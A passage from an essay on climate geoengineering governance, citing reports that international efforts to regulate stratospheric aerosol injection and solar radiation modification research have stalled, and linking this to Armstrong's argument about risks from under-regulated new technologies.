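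The negotiations have not got far either. Green reports in *A Fringe Climate Solution Moves Into the Mainstream* that Switzerland tried and failed to get the United Nations to regulate geoengineering. POST, the UK Parliament's science office, reports concern in *Governance of solar radiation modification research* that even research has no dedicated, binding international framework. Armstrong says the curse matters most for new technologies, under-regulated areas and small risks of extreme harm. Stratospheric aerosols still fit all three descriptions ten years after he wrote.
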